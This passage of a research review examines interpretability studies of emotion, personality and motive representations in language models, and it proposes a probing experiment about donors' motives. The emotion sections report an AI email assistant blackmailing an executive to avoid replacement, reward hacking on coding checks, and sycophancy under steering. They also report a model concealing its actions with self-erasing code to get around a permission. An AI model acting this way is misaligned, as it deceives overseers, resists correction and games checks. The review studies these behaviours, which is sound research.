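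For a better test, researchers can fit the same kind of map to an untrained network and check that it fails there. They can then apply the map from the trained network, without refitting it, to new kinds of stories and to swaps it wasn't trained on. Prakash and colleagues avoided much of the problem by swapping whole vectors, which leaves no map to fit. But this also transfers everything else the token holds, so the result depends on how carefully the researchers choose the two stories.

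## Emotion: a full test, from finding the vectors to rival explanations

The message about the break-in comes from a study by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who applied nearly every step of this test to emotion. They found a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 171 emotions, and used some of these directions to make the model cheat or blackmail more often in simulated tasks. They conclude that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that its representations of emotion concepts make it behave somewhat as a person with those emotions would. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

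### Extracting the vectors

The researchers had the model write its own training stories. For each of the 171 emotion words, it wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in total. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what the characters did, said and thought. In one story about desperation, David's rent check has bounced and he takes his gaming console to a pawn shop. In one about calm, a cook hears that the head chef has suddenly retired and keeps chopping vegetables.

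Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the stories back through the model and turned its activations into emotion vectors in four steps:

1. Average the activations in the residual stream over each story, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should be clear.
2. Average the results over all the stories about one emotion.
3. Subtract the average over all 171 emotions.
4. Record activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, find the directions that account for half of their variance, and remove those directions from every emotion vector.

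Suppose the activations have three entries, with an average of (3, 1, 4) for stories about fear and (2, 1, 1) for all stories. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (1, 0, 3). If neutral dialogues vary mostly in the first entry, the fourth step sets that entry to zero, leaving (0, 0, 3) as the vector for fear.

The third step works well because every topic appears equally often with every emotion. Anything the model represents about evictions in general appears in all 171 averages, so it cancels. But the model could still generate different circumstances for a calm tenant and a desperate one, and those differences would remain.

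### Checking the vectors on new text

The break-in message was one of 12 that the researchers wrote to suggest an emotion without naming it. They took the model's activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins, and compared them with the emotion vectors. The vector for the intended emotion generally scored high. This is a fairly easy test, because some of the messages contain strong verbal hints, such as "I want to scream" for anger.

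A harder test changed only the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses, for back pain. As the dose rose, the score for "afraid" rose and the score for "calm" fell. In another version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and wants help getting more. The early layers showed no clear difference between the doses, but in later layers the larger dose produced a higher score for "terrified", so the model must have combined the number with the rest of the message. This user isn't terrified, so the vector was tracking the danger, or perhaps the alarm that a reply should express, rather than the user's emotion.

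The vector scores also reflected negation. In early layers, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion gave similar scores at the emotion word, but by the late layers the negated version scored nearly zero. This is roughly what Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard requires, since someone who isn't sad may not be happy either.

Vectors made from stories might also contain parts of the stories' plots. To check this, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model with 12 of the vectors while a user asked "What just happened?" The model kept replying that the conversation had just begun, and it didn't mention events like those in the stories.

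### Why the geometry is weak evidence

The researchers next compared the vectors with human ratings of emotions. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, it correlated at 0.81 with valence (how pleasant an emotion is). The second component correlated at 0.66 with arousal (how activated or intense an emotion is).

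Sofroniew and colleagues call these correlations "not particularly surprising". They expected that a simple model of word meanings, applied to the stories or even to the emotion words alone, might show a similar structure. The correlations therefore may not be evidence of a humanlike emotional life.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) tested a version of this idea in Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. Hollowell averaged token vectors from before the first layer, where they don't yet depend on context, over new stories written by Claude. Hollowell then compared the result with vectors from a layer two thirds of the way through the model.

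| Measure | Fixed token vectors | Two thirds of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The fixed vectors are a text-only baseline because they contain information about vocabulary but not about word order or context. They already had much of the valence structure and nearly all of the similarity between neighboring emotions. Arousal depended much more on the later layers. The geometry is therefore a useful check that the emotion vectors are sensible, but vocabulary alone accounts for a good part of it.

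### Two speakers with different emotions

In most of the test messages, the user's emotion resembles the tone of a suitable reply, so it is hard to tell which one a vector tracks. Sofroniew and colleagues separated the two by having a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with an emotion randomly assigned to each speaker, so an excited person might talk to a melancholy assistant. They then extracted four sets of vectors, one for each speaker's emotion on each speaker's turns.

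| Activations recorded on | Vectors for the person's emotion | Vectors for the assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| The person's turns | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The assistant's turns | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two sets of vectors for the person's emotion were nearly perpendicular, whereas they would have matched if the model had one fixed direction for "the user is sad". The two present-speaker sets closely matched each other, and so did the two other-speaker sets. The pattern held when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names for two people.

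The model therefore seems to represent emotions relative to whoever is speaking, much as Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" and "yours".

The other-speaker vectors may also represent how to respond. When the user wrote only "Hi, Claude", steering with the present-speaker vector for fear made the model write "Please, I need help." Steering with the other-speaker vector for fear made it write "You're safe." The other-speaker vector for anger made it apologize, and the present-speaker vectors closest to that vector were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile".

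This evidence is less conclusive than the comparison of the four sets. Many of the steered replies were barely coherent. The emotions were chosen at random, but the model may have written better dialogues when the pair made sense, such as an angry person and an apologetic assistant. The vectors could then reflect those pairings.

The researchers also wrote 16 texts that gave two people different emotions and mentioned both people again later. When a word such as "her" referred back to a calm friend, the score for "calm" rose in later layers, while the score for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model seems to retrieve a person's emotion when it becomes relevant, which resembles the lookbacks in belief stories.

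### The search for a lasting emotional state

The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, but someone who has just had terrible news is usually still sad while talking about the weather. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked for a direction that represents a character's emotion at every token, even when nothing in the conversation expresses it.

They generated texts in which an introduction describes how a character feels, and the character then shows the emotion, hides it or talks about something else. They trained one linear classifier on activations from the character's words to identify which of 15 emotions the character felt, and tested it on a held-out 10% of the data.

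| What the character does | Accuracy (chance is 6.7%) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71% |
| Hides the emotion | 76% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story with a different emotion | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

Despite these promising scores, the researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned peculiarities of its training data. They had used its directions to score a large collection of natural documents, then read the highest-scoring passages. Few of these passages had any recognizable emotional content, and even their scores were very low.

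The held-out texts couldn't reveal this, because they came from the same prompts as the training texts. Several of those prompts also required the introduction to state the emotion explicitly. Attention can carry traces of such a statement into the character's later words, as it can with the system prompts in Choi and colleagues' study, and the classifier may have detected those traces. Reading the highest-scoring passages in ordinary documents is an easy way to catch a cue that the held-out texts share with the training texts.

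Hollowell ran this check numerically for the story-based vectors in Gemma. Every vector scored higher on its own stories than on natural text, with a median difference of 2.08 standard deviations. The highest-scoring natural passages usually fit the emotion, but for 53% of the vectors the highest-scoring token within them was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". In 148 cases a top document contained the emotion word itself, but that word had the highest score in only 9 of them. A highlighted passage is therefore better evidence of what a vector tracks than a highlighted word.

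The failed search also produced vectors that seem to represent the denial of an emotion rather than the emotion itself. Sofroniew and colleagues got these by averaging activations over dialogues in which a character hides an emotion, and named them emotion deflection vectors. The natural text with the highest scores on the anger deflection vector included people saying "I am not angry". In one scenario, David owes money to a man who has threatened to kill him. Steering with the fear deflection vector made David say "I'm not afraid. I'm a man."

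None of this rules out a lasting emotional state. The model could represent one nonlinearly, or keep the information at earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention.

### Preferences among 64 activities

To test whether the vectors affect what the model does, Sofroniew and colleagues started with its stated preferences. They listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people, and had the model choose between the two activities in every possible pair, presented in both orders. They then used these choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess.

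The vector scores on an activity's description predicted how much the model preferred that activity. The correlation with Elo was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". The researchers then steered the model with 35 of the vectors while it read the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain means that the model would choose an activity 77% of the time over one it had previously chosen equally often.

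Across the 35 vectors, a vector's correlation with preference strongly predicted the effect of steering with it (r = 0.85). This figure compares emotions with one another, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's preferences emotion explains. The vectors also aren't independent tests, because pleasant emotions tended to go with preferred activities and unpleasant ones with rejected activities. A single direction for valence could therefore account for much of the result.

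The steering was also very strong, with each added vector half as long as a typical activation vector. In an example in the appendix, the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.3 made the model describe defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, the model's description no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the change in preference may therefore come from the model losing track of what the activity was.

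### Blackmail and cheating

The tests of harmful behavior used much weaker steering, at a strength of 0.05. In one, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version too often recognized the scenario as a test.

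In the other test, the model must write code that passes a set of checks, but no honest solution can pass them all. In one task, the code must add up lists of numbers faster than any honest solution can. The numbers in each list checked happen to be evenly spaced, so a formula can pass, although it would give wrong answers on other lists. Exploiting the checks in this way is called reward hacking.

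| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% to 70% as the researchers increased the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to 0.1. With the "calm" vector, it fell from about 65% to 10%.

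These effects are large, and reversing the steering direction reverses them. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the increase didn't come from negative emotion in general or from just any disturbance of the model. Steering towards anger increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, then the rate fell. At high strengths, Alex told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage over Kyle. The researchers didn't count this as blackmail, so a lower rate doesn't always mean better behavior.

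The evidence that desperation normally causes blackmail is weaker. Across six versions of the scenario, with fifty replies to each, those that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" scores before the reply began. But the versions also differed in other ways that could have affected both the scores and the amount of blackmail. A mediation test like the one suggested for user models could check for this.

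The vectors also affected sycophancy. One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence, but when steered toward "loving", it told the user not to fear their gift. Steering away from "loving" made the replies less sycophantic but harsher.

### Emotions or situations

Stories about desperate people are usually also about people running out of options, so a vector made from them might represent the emotion or the situation. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the model may mainly represent features of situations, such as how few choices remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a search for emotions would find directions that correlate with these situations. Steering towards "desperate" would then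 increase cheating because it pushes the model towards a representation of having no good options.

Peiris draws mainly on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document in which Anthropic describes its tests of a later and more capable model. It includes three kinds of evidence:

- Positive emotion vectors made the model take destructive actions more often, and negative ones made it stop and think. Vectors for personality traits such as perfectionism also made it more careful, although perfectionism isn't an emotion.
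- When the model attempted an impossible proof, its "desperate" score rose, then fell once it settled on a trivial trick. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores rose as it presented the final proof, which was wrong.
- In two episodes, the model concealed what it had done. It used code that erased itself to get around a permission, and it widened a confidence interval so that its result would look less suspicious. Anthropic reported other internal measurements for these episodes, but no emotion scores.

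The proof is weak evidence against the emotional account. People are often satisfied with wrong answers, and their desperation also ends when they think they have found a way out. Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, steering with the "desperate" vector should have made the model sound desperate, and its reasoning stayed composed, but a desperate person can cheat calmly. Elsewhere, Peiris writes that this steering changed the model's tone but not its behavior, which is the reverse of what Sofroniew and colleagues found.

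The destructive actions are more of a problem, since negative emotions prevented harm there, whereas desperation increased it in the coding tasks. One reply is that different emotions have different effects. Peiris responds that an account that can name a new emotion for every result is hard to falsify. That objection is fair, but it also applies to explanations based on situations, because somebody can describe a fitting situation for almost any behavior.

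Results from the original study give some support to both explanations. The message from the Tylenol user who felt great had a high "terrified" score, which fits a representation of danger better than one of the user's feelings. But steering changed the tone of the model's writing as well as its decisions, and the "angry" vector led Alex to act against its own interests. A representation of limited options wouldn't obviously do that. Steering may also have changed how the model represented the situation, since Alex wrote without steering that Kyle "might be planning to wipe me", but was certain with the "desperate" vector that it would be "permanently destroyed in minutes".

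The two models also differ in how emotion relates to preference. In Sonnet 4.5, a vector's link with preferred activities depended mostly on the emotion's valence. In the system card's results, emotion scores on preferred tasks correlated more with arousal (0.35 to 0.43) than with valence (−0.14 to 0.22). Anthropic interpreted this as a sign of engagement rather than pleasure. The emotion a vector is named after may therefore be a poor guide to its role in another model.

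Peiris proposes to compare the emotion vectors with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers name these features by reading the texts that activate them. In the concealment episodes, features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active. If the emotion scores stayed flat in those episodes, the emotion vectors would be missing something important, and a safety monitor based on them could miss it too. In the coding tasks, the comparison would show whether reward hacking features become active before or after the "desperate" score rises.

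These comparisons would be easy for Anthropic to run, but they probably wouldn't settle the dispute. Flat emotion scores during concealment would show that emotion vectors don't capture everything, but the vectors could still represent desperation in the coding tasks. The order of events wouldn't settle it either, because people also recognize a bad situation before they become desperate. Peiris accepts that identifying the right representation would take further interventions.

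A more direct test would vary emotion and situation independently, as the false-belief stories do with beliefs and facts. Some stories would describe a trapped person who is at peace, and others a frantic person with plenty of good options. Researchers could extract one vector for desperation and another for having few options, then see which changes the rate of cheating. The existing stories already include calm characters on topics such as eviction, but nobody controlled how many options those characters had.

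### Replications in open models

Anthropic's models are closed, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude, but several have repeated parts of the study on open models. Hollowell followed the original extraction most closely, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used only nine stories per emotion, but compared two models and two sets of stories. *Gemotions*, a project published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, used 171,000 stories written by Google's Gemini and also tried steering.

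| Study | Model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.76 at best | 0.45 at best |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 at best | 0.41 at best |

Valence replicated well in *Gemotions*, where the first component again ran from pleasant to unpleasant emotions in all 11 layers tested. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used the distances between emotions instead of averaged vectors, and also found that three open models organize emotions by valence and arousal.

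The evidence for arousal is weaker. Van der Ben and colleagues found that its correlation never exceeded 0.21 in either model when Apertus wrote the stories, but reached more than 0.40 in both when Gemma wrote them. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67 with all 171 emotions, but a median of only 0.43 across random sets of 27, and so doesn't count arousal as replicated. In *Gemotions*, the second component separated stubborn and vengeful emotions from peaceful ones, which isn't quite the same as arousal.

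Gemma 2 27B also had no training as an assistant, so a model can acquire this structure just by learning to predict text. This supports the original study's assumption that the directions stay the same during later training. Sofroniew and colleagues relied on that assumption when they applied the finished model's vectors to Claude's base version. The two versions' scores correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. The later training raised scores for emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered them for "playful" and "enthusiastic".

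Hollowell had less success with the 12 emotional messages. Under the original scoring plan, the intended emotion never ranked first. After Hollowell corrected for each vector's usual score, it ranked in the top 15 of 171 emotions for every message, but Hollowell chose this correction after the first attempt failed and doesn't count the result as a finding. Hollowell also took the measurements at the end of the user's message, where the scores in Claude, too, had been less informative about the reply.

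The causal results have been tested much less. *Gemotions* repeated the blackmail experiment with Gemma 4 31B, using 100 trials per condition. The model blackmailed in 86% of trials without steering, 89% with added desperation, 91% with reduced calm and 82% with added calm. All the changes are in the expected direction, and *Gemotions* says they demonstrate a causal influence. But even the largest gap, between 82% and 91%, would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and the high baseline left little room for an increase.

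Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues tried steering, and none of these three replications repeated the experiments on reward hacking, preferences or the emotions of two speakers. The evidence on how emotion vectors affect behavior therefore still comes almost entirely from one model family.

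## Personality, preferences and motives

Personality traits and preferences are harder to test than emotions because they are patterns in what a person does across many situations. Someone frightened by a noise downstairs feels that fear at a particular moment, so a researcher can write a message that makes it clear. But if Clara leaves a party at nine, she may be an introvert, or she may have a babysitter waiting. If she takes a guaranteed $50 over a coin toss for $120 or nothing, we learn that $120 isn't enough to make her gamble, but not whether $150 would be. A motive can belong to a single act, but to identify it, we usually have to ask what the person would have done in different circumstances.

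Psychologists also disagree about which variables to measure. The best-known framework for personality, the Big Five, gives each person a score for extraversion, emotional stability, conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness. Psychologists arrived at these traits by finding questionnaire answers that vary together. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, call the framework robust but acknowledge that it is contested and has competitors.

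A trait score can also hide large differences between people. Suppose a questionnaire measures agreeableness with two statements, "I insult people" and "I take time out for others", each scored from 1 to 5, with the first scored in reverse. A rude person who always helps friends gets 1 + 5 = 6, and a polite person who never helps anyone gets 5 + 1 = 6. A network could reasonably represent these two people differently, but a probe trained on agreeableness scores would have to give them the same output.

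### Traits of fictional characters

Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. As Logan Roy, the media tycoon in *Succession*, the model strongly agreed with "I feel little concern for others". As the mobster Tony Soprano, it disagreed and mentioned its loyalty to family and friends. They used the answers to score each character on the five traits, and the model's explanations of its answers as a description of the character.

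The researchers then told the model to respond in line with each description and asked it ten questions, such as how it had made a difficult decision and what the primary colors are. For each trait, they averaged the model's activations across all characters with the same score, then used linear regression to find a direction that predicted the score.

In this study, the model had to answer as Logan Roy, so the directions may represent how it is about to talk rather than the personality it attributes to another person. To test the second possibility, researchers could apply the same directions while the model summarizes a scene about Logan Roy in its ordinary voice.

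Each trait has ten statements scored from 1 to 5, so there are only 41 possible totals and at most 41 averages to fit. A direction could fit so few points perfectly even if the scores were random, so it is important to test it on new material. Frising and Balcells told the model to respond in line with various adjectives, and the directions cleanly separated adjectives associated with high scores on a trait from those associated with low scores. But an adjective names the trait almost directly, so the result doesn't show that the model could infer extraversion from how someone behaved at parties.

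The directions for different traits were nearly perpendicular, but this is weak evidence that the model represents the traits separately, because random directions in such a large space are also nearly perpendicular. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Bhandari and colleagues that found that Big Five steering directions are geometrically dependent, so the question remains open.

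In the steering test, the model chose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten. Five were extraverted, such as "I am the life of the party", and five were introverted, such as "I have little to say". Half of the ten had also appeared in the original questionnaire. Adding the extraversion direction moved the choices steadily towards the extraverted statements. This worked best with directions from activations averaged over the whole prompt and failed with directions from the last token.

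When the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no effect at any strength. It also made little visible difference to open-ended answers, although Frising and Balcells judged these only by reading them. They suggest that explicit instructions take priority over steering. A simpler reason may be that they added the direction only at the last token of the prompt, so the model could still use attention to retrieve the unsteered description. Steering at the description's own tokens would test this.

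Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed persona vectors, which are directions for narrower traits such as sycophancy, hallucination and "evil". These directions also concern the role the model plays. According to Frising and Balcells, the method uses a language model to rate how strongly a reply expresses a trait. Sycophancy is easier to label than agreeableness because a rater can recognize flattery in one reply. But the label describes the reply, so a direction that predicts it may represent a style of answering instead of a lasting character.

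### Risk attitudes in simulated agents

Economists can measure some preferences, such as risk aversion, numerically. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play a participant in an experiment, so the study also concerns the model's role. The participant chooses between a guaranteed 50 points and a coin toss for n points or nothing. The coin toss yields n/2 points on average, so someone who cares only about the average switches to it when n passes 100. The model switched at about 125 in one setup, which looks like mild risk aversion, but at about 100 in another setup that used different software.

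The researchers then trained a probe to predict the model's choice from its activations at the end of the prompt. It was 82% accurate on held-out trials, which they take as a sign that information about preferences is linearly accessible. However, the training trials differed only in the reward and the random seed for sampling the answer, so trials with the same reward had the same prompt and the same activations at the end of it. The probe couldn't have learned to distinguish cautious participants from bold ones, because the data contained no such difference. A table that listed the more common choice at each reward would have done at least as well.

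Steering with the probe's direction moved the switching point to anywhere between about 30 and 200 points, usually within about 2 points of the researchers' target. This is impressive control over the model's behavior, but it doesn't require a representation of risk attitude. Suppose the model chooses the coin toss with probability P, where

logit P = 0.05 × (n − 125)

If steering simply adds 2.5 to the log-odds of that answer, whatever the reward, the right-hand side becomes

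0.05 × (n − 125) + 2.5 = 0.05 × (n − 75)

The switching point falls from 125 to 75, as it would if the participant had become bolder. But the prompt called the two choices "Safe Option" and "Risky Option", so the direction might only raise the probability of the word "Risky". Researchers could rule this out by giving the options neutral names, or by checking whether the same direction affects the choice between a fixed and a variable mortgage.

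To separate attitude to risk from the reward on offer, researchers could describe cautious and bold participants through their past behavior and offer them all the same gamble. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) elicited Gemma-2-9B's choices across a range of gambles and derived steering vectors from the results. These vectors concern the model's own choices rather than those of people described to it.

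Fan and colleagues also used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. The researchers labeled acceptance as altruistic, but a completely selfish player would also accept an offer of 10 points, because the alternative is zero. Since either motive could lead to acceptance, a direction that predicts acceptance can't show which motive the model represents, if either.

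### What negotiators want

In *Beyond Words*, Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA 3 models dialogues in which two people planning camping trips divide up food, water and firewood, then tried to recover each speaker's priorities from the models' activations. The three items can be ranked in six ways, so a random guess is right for one speaker about 17% of the time and for both about 3% of the time.

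| Method, 8-billion-parameter model, middle layer | First speaker | Second speaker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 17% | 17% | 3% |
| Linear probe | 10% | 23% | 2% |
| Trained decoder | 62% | 70% | 46% |

The linear probes performed near chance at every depth in all three model sizes. The decoder, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, did far better. The probes received only the last token's activations, while the decoder received those of every token, so Jafari and colleagues conclude that one token's activations don't hold enough information. That is plausible, but a decoder with access to every token could also recover what the speakers said and infer their priorities itself.

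*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) gives some reason to suspect this. The paper used an unmodified copy of the model as the decoder for similar negotiations. In Llama 3 8B, the decoder identified speakers' desires best from the first few layers, with about 40% accuracy, but accuracy fell below 10% by layer 24. Li, Shi and Deng conclude that the model encodes mental states early. However, the model has done very little processing in those first layers. At layer 0, where accuracy was already about 36%, the activations are probably still close to the individual words, and the decoder may be inferring the desires from those words.

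The decoded answers were also inconsistent. On a dataset with labels for beliefs, desires and intentions, Jafari and colleagues' decoder got all three right in only 15% of cases, compared with about 44% for people. It did much better at predicting the prices that Craigslist buyers and sellers had in mind, with an R² of up to 0.98. But speakers may state their prices, and the type of item, such as a car or a bicycle, already explains much of the variation.

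Finally, Jafari and colleagues adjusted the model so that the decoder would output a chosen belief, desire or intention. Other language models then judged whether the adjusted or the original model's next line was closer to what the person had actually said. The adjusted models won 63% and 67% of these comparisons in the two sizes tested. Some wins may have had little to do with mental states. In one example, the original model's line was about being a digital assistant without physical needs, while the adjusted model's line expressed excitement about the camping trip, so staying in character would have been enough to win.

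### The model's own motivation

A model could represent how motivated someone else is without being motivated itself. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) test whether models behave as if they have motivation of their own. They asked five models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models gave similar ratings when asked twice, and rated coding tasks higher than repetitive ones such as counting to a billion. The models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher, and their ratings correlated at 0.33 with the quality of their work.

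The researchers also added a sentence before some tasks. Telling a model that its effort was futile lowered both its rating and the quality of its work. Promising it $1,000 raised its rating but didn't reliably improve the work.

Nahum and colleagues studied only behavior and made no claim about an internal state. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with human judgments of how motivated a typical person would be, so the results could depend on what models represent about people. For example, a model might give a low rating to counting to a billion because people would hate doing it.

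*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why a model's own goals are hard to establish. We can usually guess what an animal wants, which helps us work out what it believes, but with a language model we are often unsure of both. In a pure conversation, there is also no clear difference between what a model says and what it does. This applies to Nahum and colleagues' choice test, because they stopped each model once it had named a task, before it did any work.

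The writer of a story can state what a character believes, so only the motive is left to infer. This avoids the problem in the café example, where either a preference or a belief could explain the visit.

### What a user wants from a reply

The existing experiment closest to a test of motive is about what users want. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote messages in which someone shares something they have made and wants either recognition or criticism. Both versions end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only an earlier clause differs. Kwon trained probes on the activations just before the reply and tested them on clauses with new wording. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was 100% accurate, compared with 48% for a classifier based on word counts.

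In one version, the user says outright what they want, for example "I'd rather hear the flaws now". In a harder version, the user says only that the birdhouse is a birthday present for their mother or is going into a portfolio, and the model has to infer what they want. Probes on six models were 87% to 95% accurate, compared with 65% for a classifier based on word counts. A present also sounds warmer than a portfolio, so Kwon varied warmth and intent separately. Probes trained on warm messages were then 63% to 83% accurate on neutral ones. This is decent evidence that the models represent more than warmth, although a classifier that recognizes synonyms would be a tougher baseline than word counts.

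Without steering, Qwen2.5-3B left out unwanted feedback for only 65% of the users who wanted recognition. Steering raised this to 98%, and none of 48 random directions of the same length had as large an effect. The direction may represent what the user wants, but steering with it also overrode explicit requests. When Kwon applied the same steering to users who had asked for criticism, the share who received any criticism fell from about 80% to about 10% in two of the three models tested.

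### A proposed test for a donor's motive

The experiment proposed below adapts Kwon's design to motives. Its definitions are stipulated for the test and are not findings about why people give.

Ben breaks his wrist at work, and his colleagues pass around an envelope for him. Nadia, Tom and Priya each give $50 and sign a list of donors. Before that, three things happened:

- One of them visited Ben and saw that he was skipping meals to pay his rent.
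- One of them left a box on the stairs, and everyone thinks Ben tripped over it.
- One of them heard that the manager, who is about to pick a new team leader, will read the list.

These events suggest concern, guilt and a wish for a good reputation. The test defines each motive by what the donor would have done in other circumstances.

| Motive | If the gift were anonymous | If someone had already paid Ben's rent and bills | If it turned out that Ben had fallen at home |
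|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Gives | Doesn't give | Gives |
| Guilt | Gives | Gives | Doesn't give |
| Reputation | Doesn't give | Gives | Gives |

The last column distinguishes a guilty donor from a habitual one, since both would give in every other case. Psychologists could dispute some entries. For instance, a guilty person might feel relieved once somebody else has paid the bills. The researchers should therefore ask human readers the same questions before testing a model and check how often they give the expected answers. That rate also provides a rough ceiling for the probe's accuracy.

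A model that always predicts a gift gets six of the nine answers right, so models should get credit for a donor only when all three answers about that donor are correct. Under this rule, always predicting a gift never gets credit, and random guessing gets it one time in eight.

### Keeping the wording constant

Every version of the story contains the same three events, which can be assigned to Nadia, Tom and Priya in six ways. Each version ends with the sentence "Nadia put $50 in the envelope and signed the list." If the text refers to the donors by name and never as "he" or "she", all six versions contain exactly the same words. A classifier that counts words can then identify Nadia's motive only a third of the time, which is chance.

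A classifier that counts pairs of words could still learn to associate "Nadia left" with guilt. The researchers therefore need many settings, such as a school, a fishing village and a choir, so that they can train the probe on some and test it on others. In the school, the guilty parent might have forgotten to pass on a warning about ice.

The settings should also vary the vocabulary that goes with each motive. If concern always came with hospital visits and guilt with accidents, the probe could learn those topics instead of the motives. In some settings, the concerned donor should have seen an accident and the guilty donor should have lost somebody's savings. The order of the events should vary too. Besides word counts and word pairs, the baselines should include a classifier trained on sentence vectors from a separate network, because it can detect similar meanings in different wordings.

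A probe that passes all these checks might still detect what Nadia did instead of why she gave. The test should therefore include some stories in which she has two connections to Ben but knows about only one. For example, she left the box on the stairs and never found out that Ben tripped over it, but she knows that the manager will read the list. The expected motive is reputation, so a probe that outputs guilt here is tracking who caused the accident.

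### Changing the represented motive

If the probe works, the researchers would next run an interchange intervention. They would take the component of the activations along the probe's directions from a story with a concerned donor and insert it into a story where Nadia wants a better reputation. The two stories should have different settings so that the copied activations can't carry useful information about the events.

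If the model uses a representation of motive, this swap should change two of its predictions in opposite directions. The model should now predict that Nadia would give anonymously, and that she would no longer give if somebody had already paid Ben's bills. Its prediction of how she responds to the news that Ben fell at home should stay the same. A direction for generosity in general couldn't produce this pattern, because it would make a gift more likely in every case. The swap should also leave unrelated predictions unchanged, such as how much money Nadia gave and who will choose the team leader.

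Swaps that involve guilt are harder to interpret. If the researchers insert guilt into a donor who did nothing wrong, the donor feels guilty for no reason, and it is unclear whether the cause of Ben's fall should matter.

The timing of the swap may also be a problem. Models look back for a character's belief when a question makes it relevant, and a model might infer Nadia's motive then too, rather than when it reads that she gives the money. So the researchers should also try the swap at the end of the question. But the activations there may already contain the answer, and copying them could transfer "yes" or "no" instead of a motive.

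Researchers can distinguish transferring the motive from transferring only the answer by using two questions whose original answer is "no". They take activations from the concerned donor's story with the question about paid bills, and insert them into the reputation story with the question about anonymity. If the swap transfers only the answer, the output will still be "no". If it transfers the motive, the output should change to "yes", because a concerned donor gives anonymously.

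### Results for and against

There would be good evidence that the model represents a motive if the probe beat the best text baseline in new settings and identified the right motive when Nadia didn't know about one of her connections, and if a swap produced the predicted changes. The probing result alone would be weaker evidence.

| Result | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The probe works only in the settings it was trained on | It learned particular events |
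| The sentence-vector classifier does as well as the probe in new settings | There is no evidence of an inference beyond the general meaning of the sentences |
| The probe outputs guilt when Nadia doesn't know about the accident | It tracks who caused harm |
| The swap makes a gift more likely in every case | The direction represents generosity or the answer "yes" |
| The swap also changes unrelated predictions | The edit damaged the model or transferred other information |
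| The model answers all three questions correctly, but no swap changes its answers | It may work out each answer from the events without a shared estimate of motive |

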